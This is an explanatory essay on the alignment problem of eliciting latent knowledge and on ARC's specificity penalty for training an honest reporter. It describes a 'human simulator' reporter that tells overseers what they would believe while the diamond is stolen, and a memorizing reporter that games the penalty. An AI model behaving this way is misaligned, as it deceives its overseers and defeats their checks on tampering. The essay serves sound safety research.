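# Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors: a proposal for eliciting latent knowledge

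## The problem: an honest reporter and one that imitates human judgment

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that its trainers cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, set out the problem in December 2021 and described its core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a series of training methods that might solve the problem and look for a situation in which each would fail.

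The specificity penalty steers training away from any question-answering component that would work equally well with many different prediction models. The argument for it starts by comparing two question-answering components, one that reports what the prediction model contains and one that imitates human judgment. They give the same answers to every question that humans can check.

### The SmartVault

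ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The right combination of these can stop even very sophisticated thieves, but no human can operate them well enough, so an AI system does. At its core is the predictor, a model trained to take camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and forecast what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. Humans watch the forecast footage and rate it. Another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure looks through many action sequences for one whose forecast has a high predicted rating.

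This search doesn't distinguish plans that protect the diamond from plans that only make it appear safe on camera. Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or feed the camera a false image. The predicted footage would still show a diamond on its pedestal, so the human would approve the plan. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A capable enough system might get around any set of sensors, and they think having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from your own security system is already a bad situation.

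Yet the predictor has the missing information in some form. It correctly forecasts footage that has stopped showing the real room, and it could hardly do so if nothing in its computation reflected the tampering. That is roughly what "knowing" means in this setting. ARC defines it only through informal criteria, one of which is that some feature of the predictor's computation reliably tracks the fact and improves its forecasts as a result. If a human could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an answer based on that feature, a "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if the human didn't understand how the theft worked.

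The reporter is meant to give this answer. ARC pictures the predictor as working in two stages: it first infers an internal description of the situation (the latent state), and then turns that description into footage. Developers attach the reporter to the latent state and train it to answer questions in human language. The training questions need reliable answers, so developers collect easy cases, such as footage from a vault controlled by a weak AI, where any tampering is crude enough for a human to spot. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly in cases that humans cannot follow. This hope has some basis, because the latent state already describes the situation, and putting that description into words may well be the most natural way to answer.

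### The direct translator and the human simulator

To find out what else training might produce, Christiano and colleagues assume a simple predictor, a Bayes net, which is a graph in which each node is a variable and arrows with probabilities link it to the variables it depends on. A node can be as coarse as whether the diamond is in the room or as fine as the voltage on a wire. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the nodes for the actions and the footage so far, computes the joint probability distribution of all the other nodes given those values, and outputs the part that concerns future footage. They assume that humans also reason with a Bayes net, but one with different nodes.

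The honest reporter, which ARC calls the direct translator, computes the value of each human node from the predictor's nodes. Suppose the human has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for what is at each point in space. The direct translator finds the diamond by going through the predictor's nodes and sets the human node to the matching value. Then it answers the question from the human nodes, as a person would.

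The human simulator uses almost none of the information in the latent state. It extracts the recorded footage, the actions and the predicted footage, works out what a human would conclude from seeing them, and gives that conclusion as its answer.

Let *z* be the latent state, *v* the recorded and predicted footage, *a* the actions and *q* the question. The direct translator computes Answer(*q*, *T*(*z*)), where *T* translates the predictor's nodes into human ones. The human simulator computes Answer(*q*, *H*(*v*, *a*)), where *H* is human inference from the evidence. Both apply Answer as the final step, but *T* fills the human's nodes with what the human ought to believe, while *H* fills them with what the human would believe after watching the video.

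Suppose a plan corrupts the camera feed while a robber leaves with the diamond. The predictor's distribution puts high probability on the tampering, and its forecast shows an undisturbed pedestal. When asked whether the diamond is in the room, the direct translator finds it in the robber's pack and answers "no". The human simulator looks at a video of a diamond and a list of actions that a human can't interpret, and answers "yes". With the human simulator, the search can still choose any plan that fools people.

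### Why the training data cannot decide

In an easy case, a human can tell what happened from the footage and the actions, so *H*(*v*, *a*) and *T*(*z*) lead to the same answer. If every training case is easy and every label is correct, the two reporters behave identically on the training set and have the same loss, the number that gradient descent reduces by adjusting the reporter's parameters step by step. The data therefore don't steer training toward one reporter over the other.

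Errors in the labels favor the human simulator. If a human wrongly marks one stolen diamond as safe, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and the direct translator does not, so the human simulator gets the lower loss. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside. They think developers could make errors very rare, for instance by penalizing a reporter only when a human is confident that its answer is worse than some alternative. They also expect that a method that favored the direct translator on perfect labels would still work with a few bad ones. If 10,000 examples were enough to train the direct translator, for example, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should do no harm. Starting with perfect labels seems right, since the two reporters get the same loss even then.

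Labeling harder cases would rule out some reporters that imitate human judgment, but not all of them. To produce such labels, a human could operate the vault, try to fool other humans, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits flaw 9. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 gets the question wrong, but one that imitates a more thorough human, who checks all hundred, gets it right. AI assistants could teach the operator new science so that even harder cases could be labeled, but a reporter could still get those right by imitating the best-informed human that the training budget allows. It would then miss any tampering that relies on something outside even that person's understanding.

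*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) gives a formal version of this part of the argument. It defines ELK with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards, and counts an answer as honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model of the world. The paper proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in training is dishonest. It also proves that if the evaluator is always right in training but sometimes wrong elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce one that simulates the evaluator.

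The second theorem assumes indifference between solutions that fit the data equally well. A regularizer is an extra training penalty meant to remove that indifference, so one that reliably favored the direct translator would fall outside the theorem. Friedl and colleagues do not discuss regularizers, so their result is not evidence for or against the specificity penalty. They also assume that the agent and the world it describes share one set of variables, which leaves out the translation between unlike models that is central to ARC's harder cases.

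### The builder and the breaker

ARC tests proposals on paper through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker responds with a test case, which describes how the predictor and the human might reason. The builder then says what the desired reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could find instead. The builder can object that the case makes no sense, ask for more detail until a contradiction appears, or argue that training would choose the desired reporter. If none of this works, the builder must propose another method. The example so far is one round of this game. The method was to train on easy questions, the test case was a predictor and a human with different Bayes nets, and the bad reporter was the human simulator.

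The two sides do not carry equal burdens. The builder's method has to work however the predictor turns out to reason, while the breaker needs a single coherent case, however improbable. In an earlier essay, *My research methodology*, Christiano describes the same practice and gives an example of how a breaker can lose. He had imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating physics at the level of atoms. The story turned out to be inconsistent, because the simulation would have to include the computer that runs it. (The reprieve was short. A version in which the AI reasons at a low level about only some parts of the world brought the difficulty back.)

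A counterexample must also involve a clear failure, so the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it has the information to do better. A case where someone swaps the diamond qualifies, but one where someone replaces its atoms one at a time over many years does not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether it is still the same diamond.

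Christiano and colleagues hold methods to a worst-case standard because they worry that a method which works on AI systems of roughly human ability could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. They also think that worst-case work goes faster, because one can examine many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. One objection is that no real neural network is a tidy Bayes net. They reply that a realistic predictor will probably do something similar in places, and that it would be strange for a method to work on the messy system but fail on the simple one. This is a persuasive reason to begin with simple cases, but a method with a known counterexample might still work on the systems that people actually train, even though it has no worst-case guarantee. Christiano put the chance that ELK has any worst-case solution at perhaps 50%.

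### Penalties on complexity and computation time

With a regularizer, training minimizes *L* + λ*R*, where *L* is the question-answering loss, *R* is the penalty and λ sets its weight. Since *L* is the same for both reporters, training favors the one with the smaller *R*. The task is to find a penalty *R* that is always smaller for the direct translator.

A penalty on complexity may favor the direct translator when the predictor is small, because the human simulator must contain the whole human model and a procedure for inference in it, whereas the direct translator needs only a recipe for finding each human concept in the predictor. But the human simulator's complexity depends on the human's model and stays fixed, while the direct translator's can grow with the predictor. To count the people in a room, a translator might have to work from rigid bodies in one predictor, from molecules in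 a larger one, and from atoms or fields in one larger still. The recipe gets longer each time, and at some size it becomes longer than a description of the human. (ARC works through a precise version in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by fixed rules.) A penalty on computation time has a similar problem, because if the predictor has ten trillion nodes, even a simple answer may require looking at many of them. This counterexample is weaker, however, because inference can be very hard and the direct translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. The human simulator therefore stays faster only if the training questions do not require too much inference. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever dataset that would give the direct translator a lasting advantage in speed.

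They also tried penalizing the reporter for getting its information late in the predictor's computation. A reporter that needs the predicted footage, which comes at the end, looks suspicious because the predictor must determine where the diamond is before it can determine what the camera will show. But the predictor can sometimes determine what a human will believe before it determines the truth. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will go through with the theft only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that no human will believe the diamond was stolen, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter that stops at that point and answers "the diamond is safe" uses less computation, but it is wrong whenever the robber goes on to steal the diamond.

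All these penalties measure how much work a reporter does, and honest reporting can take a lot of work if the predictor is large enough. The specificity penalty is instead based on how closely the reporter depends on the particular predictor it reads.

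## Why an honest reporter should fit fewer predictors, and how to penalize the rest

The direct translator is like a dictionary written for one predictor. To tell whether the diamond is in the room, it might test whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes have the same value. This test is useful only if those nodes have the meanings the translator assigns to them. The translator needs a similar rule for every other human concept, so it depends on many details of the predictor's Bayes net, and many changes to the net would turn its answers into gibberish. For example, renumbering the nodes would break the translator without changing the predictor's forecasts.

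The human simulator reads only the nodes for the footage and the actions. If someone replaced the rest of the net but kept the way it represents video, the human simulator would still give sensible answers. It would work whether the predictor modeled atoms or whole objects. It would work even if the predictor's forecasts were wrong, because a person can still describe footage of something that will never happen.

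Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing a reporter for this generality. Their specificity penalty is the logarithm of the number of predictors that the reporter is consistent with, and they would use it alongside a penalty on complexity or computation time. A reporter is consistent with a predictor, roughly, if the reporter's answers look plausible to a human given the predictor's forecasts. The direct translator and the human simulator should both be consistent with the real predictor, since both fit the training data, but the human simulator should be consistent with far more of the other predictors.

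A human may well find a true answer implausible, for example when the direct translator reports a theft that the footage does not show. The consistency check therefore has the same weakness as the training labels and needs a similar precaution, which is to ask questions that a human expects to be able to answer unambiguously.

### What the logarithm measures

The logarithm puts the number of predictors on the same scale as complexity, because picking one item out of *K* takes log₂ *K* bits. Xu gave an example in a comment collected in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*. Suppose a predictor takes 1,000 bits to write down, and a reporter is consistent with only eight possible predictors. Anyone who has the reporter can then specify which of the eight is the real predictor in three bits, so knowing the reporter saves 997 bits.

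In general, let the predictor take *n* bits and the reporter *r* bits, and let the reporter be consistent with *K* of the 2ⁿ possible predictors. The saving is *s* = *n* − log₂ *K*. To specify both components, one writes down the reporter and then says which of the *K* predictors is the real one, which takes *r* + log₂ *K* bits, or *r* + *n* − *s*. A complexity penalty on the reporter plus the specificity penalty therefore adds up to the description length of the whole pair. (This holds only if the two penalties have equal weight.)

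Christiano and colleagues think the penalty is more than an arbitrary trick because the direct translator's parameters could do "double duty" by defining the reporter and helping to define the predictor. The direct translator may be long, but if the human's model is already known, describing how it corresponds to the predictor's model also gives a lot of information about the predictor. Cotra made the same point when a reader asked about the idea, saying that one should be able to reconstruct the AI's Bayes net from the human's net and the true correspondence. A reporter that only runs human inference on the footage discards the predictor's intermediate conclusions, so it helps little in reconstructing them.

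Some invented numbers show how this could change the result of training. Suppose the predictor takes 1,000,000 bits. The human simulator is short, but it does little to narrow down the predictor, since it works with any predictor whose footage is in the right format and makes sense to a person. The direct translator is ten times as long, but most of its length describes where things are in the predictor.

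| Reporter | Its own length | Bits it saves | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000,800 |
| Direct translator | 10,000 | 9,500 | 1,000,500 |

Without the savings, the totals would be 1,001,000 bits for the human simulator and 1,010,000 for the direct translator, so a complexity penalty would select the human simulator by 9,000 bits. With the savings, the direct translator's total is 300 bits shorter.

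The predictor's million bits appear in both totals, so the comparison depends on *r* − *s*, the part of each reporter's length that gives no information about the predictor. That part is 800 bits for the human simulator and 500 for the direct translator. The penalty might therefore also handle the counterexample to plain complexity penalties, in which the direct translator grows with the predictor. If a larger predictor needed a translator of 100,000 bits, but that translator saved 99,500, the difference would still be 500.

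The proposal depends on whether the savings would keep up in this way. The argument makes it plausible that a longer dictionary narrows down the predictor more, but it includes no estimate of how much more. Christiano and colleagues saw significant promise in the method when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they thought was the typical case. A large saving also doesn't prove that a reporter is honest, since one that memorizes its predictor would have a large saving too.

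### An earlier version with two heads

Christiano had worked out a similar scheme earlier in 2021, for a model that answers questions about future events. The model contains a detailed world model that includes the people who answer the training questions. An "intended" output head translates facts in the world model into natural language, while an "instrumental" head looks up what those people would say. Christiano supposed that the intended head takes 10,000 bits to specify and the instrumental head only 1,000, because the instrumental head just has to point to the answers of people already in the world model. If the world model takes *N* bits, where *N* is a trillion, the instrumental version takes *N* + 1,000 bits in total and the intended one *N* + 10,000, so a simplicity penalty favors the instrumental version.

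Christiano's remedy was to learn both heads and use their agreement to save bits elsewhere. We can picture choosing the parameters in two stages. The first stage fixes both heads and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions, and takes *N*/2 + 11,000 bits. The second stage fills in the rest at random, again and again, until the two heads agree on the training questions. For the heads to agree, the people in the world model have to use language correctly. He assumed that a random model of people would do so with a probability of about 2^(−10,000), the same as the chance that a random 10,000-bit head is the intended one. Conditioning on agreement then saves 10,000 bits, so the second stage takes *N*/2 − 10,000 bits.

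The total is *N* + 1,000 bits, the same as for the instrumental version alone. Christiano concluded that the method could produce this tie but could not favor the intended answers. A model can always make its heads agree by replacing the instrumental head with a copy of the intended one, or by building that copy into the world model. This takes no more bits than the intended head itself, so agreement can never save more than those 10,000 bits. To break the tie, he proposed adding carefully labeled questions that people would ordinarily get wrong, though he called the assumptions behind this step "somewhat-heroic".

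The specificity penalty has more room to favor honesty than a model with two heads does, because the direct translator and the human simulator are separate candidates. The two-headed model has to include the instrumental head even when the intended head works perfectly, and that head accounts for the remaining 1,000 bits. A direct translator doesn't need to include a human simulator, so its total penalty can be lower if it recovers enough of its own length by helping to specify the predictor. Part of this advantage depends on the human simulator having to supply a model of the human. If the predictor also contains humans, both reporters help equally to specify that part of it. Christiano and colleagues note that the translator must then make up for its extra length by compressing the rest of the predictor.

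After working on the two-headed scheme with Christiano, Hubinger analyzed it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Hubinger, 2021). He replaces the two heads with one that answers questions and another that checks a condition on the remaining parameters, which makes it easier to see how much freedom the scheme allows. A model can impose any condition on those parameters by using the bits needed to describe it, and agreement with honest answers is only one such condition. Another condition that has a short description and rules out many world models can save more bits than its description uses, without making the answers honest.

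### Searching for a simpler predictor

There are 2^(1,000,000) candidate predictors, too many to check one by one for consistency with a reporter. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask how hard it is to find a consistent predictor, rather than how many exist. Their pseudocode searches for the simplest alternative predictor that is consistent with the reporter.

Let θ be the parameters of the real predictor and ρ those of the reporter. A function *C*(θ, ρ) measures how badly the two fit together:

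1. It draws the first part of a video and a sequence of actions from the dataset.
2. It runs the predictor on them, samples a latent state, and samples the footage that the predictor expects to follow.
3. A human sees the video and the actions and poses a question.
4. The reporter answers from the latent state, and the human assigns a loss to the answer.

The rest of the video comes from the predictor rather than a recording, so a candidate can score well even if its forecasts are false, as long as the reporter's answers match the footage it forecasts. The procedure must allow this because it has to try the reporter on predictors of imaginary worlds.

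The search then minimizes *L*(θ) = *C*(θ, ρ) + ‖θ‖² by gradient descent, starting from the real predictor. The term ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of the parameters and serves as a rough measure of complexity. (Christiano and colleagues say it is probably not the most realistic choice.) If θ′ is the alternative that the search finds, the penalty is

*R* = *L*(θ) − *L*(θ′) + ‖ρ‖².

The last term penalizes the reporter's own complexity. If both predictors fit the reporter about equally well, the difference *L*(θ) − *L*(θ′) is how much more complex the real predictor is than it needs to be for the reporter to work.

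With the human simulator, the search can remove almost everything from the predictor and keep a small program that generates believable videos. *L*(θ′) is then low, so the penalty includes nearly all of the real predictor's complexity. With the direct translator, the alternative predictor must still have suitable values in node 38, node 187 and every other node the translator reads, and these values must fit together in ways that make sense to a human. *L*(θ′) stays higher, so the penalty is smaller.

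The same calculation in bits gives the totals in the table. Suppose the simplest predictor consistent with the human simulator takes 200 bits and the simplest one consistent with the direct translator takes 9,500. The human simulator's penalty is then 1,000,000 − 200 + 1,000 = 1,000,800, and the direct translator's is 1,000,000 − 9,500 + 10,000 = 1,000,500.

The search gives the same figures as the count only if the simplest consistent predictor accounts for most of the total. If that predictor takes *m* bits, the other *n* − *m* bits of a full-length description can take any value, so at least 2^(*n*−*m*) descriptions are consistent with the reporter and the saving is at most *m*. If many slightly longer predictors are also consistent, the true saving is smaller. Hubinger uses a similar approximation for the two-headed scheme and calls it "somewhat sketchy". Christiano conjectured that the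 approximation is never off by more than a constant factor, but Hubinger is not much reassured without a proof or an estimate of the factor. In the example above, the direct translator's margin is only 300 bits, so a small error in its saving could reverse the result.

### Predictors for which nothing happens

The simplest predictor that fits a reporter might have almost nothing to do with the real world. For example, it might always predict video of a still room with a diamond on a pedestal, whatever the actions. Given this video, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, which is plausible. But a predictor that is nearly as simple also fits the direct translator. It only has to hold a few nodes at fixed values that the translator interprets as "the diamond is on the pedestal", and it needs no working account of robbers or cameras.

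If the search finds such a predictor for both reporters, the direct translator loses its advantage. Suppose each reporter saves only 50 bits in the earlier example. The totals become 1,000,950 for the human simulator and 1,009,950 for the direct translator, so training again selects the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues think the consistency check must therefore cover conditional probabilities as well as answers about sampled videos. A human who believes that objects tend to stay where they are has a view about how likely a block is to be in a certain place, given that it was there a moment ago. The human also has views about what tends to follow a break-in. A predictor that is certain nothing will happen would fail these checks because it assigns far too little probability to almost every event.

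Christiano and colleagues do not know how to design such checks in general. The checks must allow for mistakes in human beliefs without becoming so loose that everything passes, and someone must choose the range of situations they cover. Probabilities might not be the right thing to compare. They left the details open because they did not think this was the main obstacle, but the penalty depends on those details. Too weak a check would let the search find an empty world, and too strict a check could reject the direct translator for disagreeing with a human who was wrong.

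Hubinger found a closely related problem in the two-headed scheme, where part of the model of human behavior is filled in to make the heads agree. Agreement is easier if the model says that people always avoid some complicated event. His example is a person who lives for a million years. The training data contain no such case, and describing what the person would do would take a lot of information. If the people in the world model never choose to live that long, the heads do not have to agree about that case, and the description of the world gets shorter. The resulting model fits all the training data but describes people incorrectly.

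This problem is more damaging than the corresponding one with the specificity penalty. Under that penalty, the simplified world belongs to the alternative predictor, so it distorts the penalty but doesn't change the real predictor's forecasts. In the two-headed scheme, the simplified world becomes part of the model that people would use. Christiano had suggested holding the intended head fixed while gradient descent adjusts the model for agreement, which would remove the incentive to simplify the world. Hubinger worked out a version of this that gives the intended model a factor-of-two advantage over the event-avoiding one, but he thought some cases might be severe enough to overcome it.

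### Reporters that make the search fail

The pseudocode also relies on gradient descent finding a simple consistent predictor if one exists. Training rewards the reporter for a high *L*(θ′), which occurs either when no simple predictor fits or when the search fails to find the ones that do. Suppose a reporter is consistent with many simple predictors, but any small step from the real predictor toward one of them makes its answers much worse. Gradient descent would stay near its starting point, so *L*(θ′) would almost equal *L*(θ), and the penalty would be as low as if the reporter worked with only one predictor.

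Running the search for longer would take a lot of compute, since the pseudocode already starts a new optimization every time it updates the reporter. It also would not help if training could find a reporter that made the search even harder. Christiano and colleagues would instead train the alternative predictor alongside the real one, carrying it over from each update to the next. Christiano had suggested something similar for the two-headed scheme, comparing it to generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. The best response to a network changes only slowly as that network learns, so its opponent can keep adjusting without starting again.

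Under the proposal, a real algorithm would measure how much the reporter compresses each step of the predictor's training, rather than how much it compresses the finished predictor. The proposal treats this as necessary for the method to be correct, as well as for saving computation. The reporter would get credit for information that helps specify the changes gradient descent made. Because training already found a way through those steps, the measurement would not depend on a separate search from the finished predictor to a much simpler one. The pseudocode does not include this step-by-step comparison.

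## The first counterexample: a reporter that memorizes its predictor

The specificity penalty favors reporters that work with few predictors, so a dishonest reporter can reduce its penalty by giving useful answers only when it recognizes the predictor. Christiano and colleagues describe a human simulator that stores a description of the predictor it expects to find. Before answering a question, it compares a small, randomly chosen part of the actual predictor with the description. It answers as a human simulator would if the two match, and with nonsense otherwise.

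On the real predictor, this memorizing reporter behaves exactly like an ordinary human simulator. With any other predictor, some checks fail and some answers make no sense. Strictly speaking, it is consistent with only one predictor, which is the fewest possible.

Even one check per question is enough to make the reporter give some nonsense answers unless the predictor is exactly right. Christiano and colleagues point out that a few checks can make the memorizing reporter more sensitive to the predictor's details than the direct translator is. The translator reads only the nodes that bear on human concepts, whereas a random check can test any part of the predictor. Each check also takes very little computation, so a penalty on computation time barely affects the memorizing reporter, and only the bits it uses for memorizing can count against it.

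### Why specificity and complexity need equal weight

In the earlier example, the predictor takes 1,000,000 bits and the human simulator takes 1,000. The memorizing reporter therefore takes 1,001,000 bits, ignoring the few needed for the checking procedure. It works with only one predictor, so the logarithm of the count is zero and its total is also 1,001,000. The direct translator's total is 1,000,500, so the proposal favors the honest reporter by 500 bits.

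That result depends on giving the two penalties equal weight. If developers multiply the log-count by a weight *w*, a reporter of *r* bits that fits *K* predictors has a total of *r* + *w* log₂ *K*:

| Reporter | Its own length | log₂ *K* | Total, *w* = ½ | Total, *w* = 1 | Total, *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 999,800 | 500,900 | 1,000,800 | 2,000,600 |
| Direct translator | 10,000 | 990,500 | 505,250 | 1,000,500 | 1,991,000 |
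| Memorizing reporter | 1,001,000 | 0 | 1,001,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,001,000 |

The memorizing reporter wins easily at double weight, and the plain human simulator wins at half weight. Storing one more bit of the predictor makes a reporter one bit longer but halves the number of predictors it fits, which lowers the total by the weight, *w*. If *w* is greater than 1, storing another bit always lowers the total overall, so the best reporter memorizes everything. If *w* is less than 1, the translator gets only partial credit for the information its dictionary gives about the predictor, and its extra length counts against it. This is why Christiano and colleagues would let developers tune the balance between speed and complexity, but say that the balance between specificity and complexity must be exactly one for one.

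With these numbers, the translator wins only if *w* lies in a narrow range, between about 0.968 and 1.0005. The upper limit is so close to 1 because the translator's lead of 500 bits is small compared with the predictor's million bits. A larger predictor would bring the limit closer still. The pseudocode gives both penalties the same weight, but it measures complexity by the sum of squared parameters, and a unit of that measure might not correspond to the same number of bits in the reporter as in the predictor.

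### When the predictor is shorter than its translator

Even with the correct weight, the translator has the lowest total only while the predictor takes many bits to store. If the predictor shrinks to 500 bits and the reporters stay as they are, the translator's total is at least 10,000 bits, because the log-count can't be negative. The human simulator's total is at most 1,500, with 1,000 for itself and at most 500 to specify the real predictor. The memorizing reporter's total is also 1,500, so the honest translator's total is at least 8,500 bits higher than either.

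More generally, let the translator take *t* bits, the human simulator *h* and the predictor *n*. The memorizing reporter's total is *h* + *n*, and the translator's is at least *t*, so the translator must lose if *t* > *h* + *n*. It can lose at a smaller *t* if it saves fewer than *n* bits on the predictor.

No reporter can save more bits than the predictor contains, so a longer translator will not always save more bits, contrary to the earlier hope. Christiano and colleagues do not find this failure surprising, because a very short predictor leaves almost nothing for the translator to help define.

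A short predictor can still need a long translator. The counterexample relies on a predictor that has a short description but takes an enormous amount of computation to run, such as a low-level model of physics. Such a model can have one or more nodes for every atom at every moment, but its description is short because all the nodes follow the same few laws. Those laws don't specify which arrangements of atoms a human would call a diamond, so the translator has to supply that information.

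### A Game of Life world

Christiano and colleagues make the case more precise with the Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

The predictor in this world has access to the rules. It starts with a probability distribution over possible histories of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with what the humans have observed, rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one, and uses them to forecast further observations. The humans see only the number of live cells in each 1000-by-1000 block.

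Humans have worked out a theory of objects from these counts. One type, which they call D, has size 5 and moves diagonally. Another, E, has size 13 and moves along a row or column at twice the speed. They call a confusing region "Active" if its count keeps changing and "Stable" if it does not. They also know rough regularities, for example that two objects become Active when they collide and that an Active region emits a D on 2% of steps. They ask questions like "What is the probability that there is an E here at time 95?"

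The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that corresponds to an E and adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears at the right place and time. The human simulator reduces each history to block counts, works out what a human would infer from them, and averages the human's answers, weighted by the predictor's probabilities.

An earlier write-up of the idea, *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, shows how these methods can disagree. In its example, humans distinguish "still life", which stays the same, from "soup", which churns unpredictably. They build thick walls of still life to protect a glider, a small moving pattern whose path they care about. An adversary then turns part of a wall into soup that regulates its own cell counts so that it looks like still life. Inferring the wall's state from the counts leads to the conclusion that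 it is intact, although the predictor's model of the cells contains the soup that could let the adversary through.

The translator's length depends mainly on the patterns it has to store, and it grows in proportion to the number of cells in them. A pattern that fills a whole block has a million cells and could take a million bits to store if it has no regularity. Christiano and colleagues expect the human theory to grow more slowly, because a larger spaceship can still move by a simple rule. The three rules of the game stay the same length. For large enough objects, the translator is therefore longer than the human simulator, and it can also become longer than the simulator and the predictor combined.

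Penalizing computation time does not favor the honest reporter either. To find an object, the translator must compare every cell in the pattern, so its work also grows in proportion to the pattern's size. Christiano and colleagues assume that human observations become coarser as human objects get larger, so the work of human inference grows more slowly than the translator's. At some size, the honest reporter is both longer and slower than the dishonest one.

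Memorizing the dynamics, on the other hand, is easy. A reporter could store the three rules, pick one cell at one moment, count its live neighbors and check whether the cell's next state follows them. If the predictor used different rules, repeating this check would soon reveal it.

### Starting conditions

The rules determine how cells change but not how they are arranged at the start, and a predictor of a real room needs both. It must give a high probability to rooms that contain people, who are complicated arrangements of atoms. Christiano and colleagues raise this as a possible objection to their own counterexample. The distribution over starting conditions would have to include all of the predictor's information about human psychology, so the predictor might not be short after all.

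Christiano and colleagues reply that this extra length doesn't favor the translator, since both reporters save the same number of bits on it. Suppose a description of people adds 1,000 bits to the 500-bit predictor, and each reporter saves all of them. The human simulator's total is still at most 1,500 bits and the translator's is still at least 10,000. The translator is 9,000 bits longer than the human simulator, and it can save at most 500 bits on the rest of the predictor. They call this "treading water", because the comparison is the same as if the predictor contained no humans.

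This answer works better for people than for the other things in the room. The starting distribution must also make it likely that the room contains a camera, a pedestal and a diamond. If the predictor includes an atomic-level description of what diamonds look like, the translator needs much the same description, so the translator's parameters could help to define the predictor after all. Similarly, a Game of Life predictor that assigns high probability to large spaceships at the start would have to include a description of their patterns.

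But a predictor could start with much simpler conditions, and the complicated objects could arise from them. Christiano and colleagues mention that humans might evolve within the predictor's model instead of appearing in its starting conditions. The predictor's description would then contain no ready-made account of people for a reporter to compress. They suggest treating such cases like other predictors that do their own learning or optimization, a part of ELK for which they have only preliminary ideas. They doubt that starting conditions can save the specificity penalty but acknowledge that "the question isn't completely settled".

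### Whether training would find the memorizing reporter

Even if the memorizing reporter exists, gradient descent might never find it. Storing a copy of the predictor so as to give nonsense answers about all the others seems an odd thing to learn. Christiano and colleagues set aside some contrived reporters, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect realistic regularization to rule them out.

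The "banana" rule makes a reporter more complex with no benefit, whereas checking the predictor lowers the specificity penalty. Training could also approach memorization gradually. A human simulator that checks one feature of the predictor works with fewer alternative predictors than one that checks none, and further checks reduce the number again. If specificity has even slightly too much weight, each added check lowers the total penalty, though this doesn't prove that gradient descent would take these steps.

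With equal weights, the objection also matters less than it first appears to, because the plain human simulator already beats the translator when the predictor takes only 500 bits. The memorizing reporter becomes important if developers try to fix this by weighting specificity more heavily. At a weight of 20, a human simulator that saves no bits has a total of 11,000, and a translator that identifies the predictor completely has a total of 10,000. The translator would win if these were the only two candidates, but the memorizing reporter's total is still 1,500. If training reliably failed to find memorizing reporters, a heavy specificity penalty might work in practice.

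The oddness of the memorizing reporter is not enough to answer the counterexample under the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) worst-case standard. A builder would need a reason why training always misses that reporter. ARC's *ELK prize results* (2022) still uses a reporter that tests the predictor, and behaves inconsistently if the test fails, as the counterexample to this penalty. It also rejects a stronger penalty, where the counterexample is a version of the reporter with obfuscated workings.

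### Compressing the reporter as well

Christiano and colleagues still found the idea promising for predictors much more complex than their reporters. They also thought it unlikely that an AI would understand the world entirely through some deeper level of physics. But they considered cases where the translation is more complex than the predictor to be the hardest for ELK, and the penalty fails in those cases.

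The proposed repair is to shorten the translator too. The specificity penalty uses consistency with human expectations to save bits on the predictor, and similar consistency could save bits on the reporter. Training would directly optimize only one part of the reporter. A second search would fill in the rest to make the whole reporter consistent with what humans believe, and the first part would be scored by how well the completed reporter answers questions.

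If the predictor represents the world in terms of quarks, for example, the reporter could describe a diamond as an arrangement of quarks that is rare, occurs in the earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly, instead of storing a full account of which arrangements are diamonds. The second search would then look for an arrangement that fits. A few facts may be enough to single out diamonds, so this description could take fewer bits than the human simulator, which has to include everything a human knows about them. In the Game of Life, the reporter could replace the stored pattern for an E with a short description of how an E moves and let the search find the cells.

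The repair would be most useful where the specificity penalty is weakest. If 800 bits were enough to specify the 10,000-bit translator, the translator and the 500-bit predictor would total at most 1,300 bits. A human simulator that saved no bits would total 1,500, so the honest translator could again score better.

The main difficulty is specifying which reporters the second search may return. A human simulator also treats diamonds as rare, hard and sparkly, because it reproduces what humans believe about them. Unless the reporter's directly optimized part excludes human simulation, the second search may find a human simulator. The description that excludes it must also be short, or the savings disappear. Christiano and colleagues see an advantage in letting training learn this restriction, since much of their work so far had tried to design one by hand. But they do not know whether a suitable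 restriction exists, so the possibility of learning one does not reassure them much.

### Using the penalty in practice

Christiano and colleagues also say that if someone handed them a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would train many different reporters on the same predictor and treat a plan as problematic if any of them reported tampering. Some reporters would combine specificity, complexity and speed penalties, with different definitions of complexity and different balances between speed and complexity. Others would use different regularizers, network architectures or training data.

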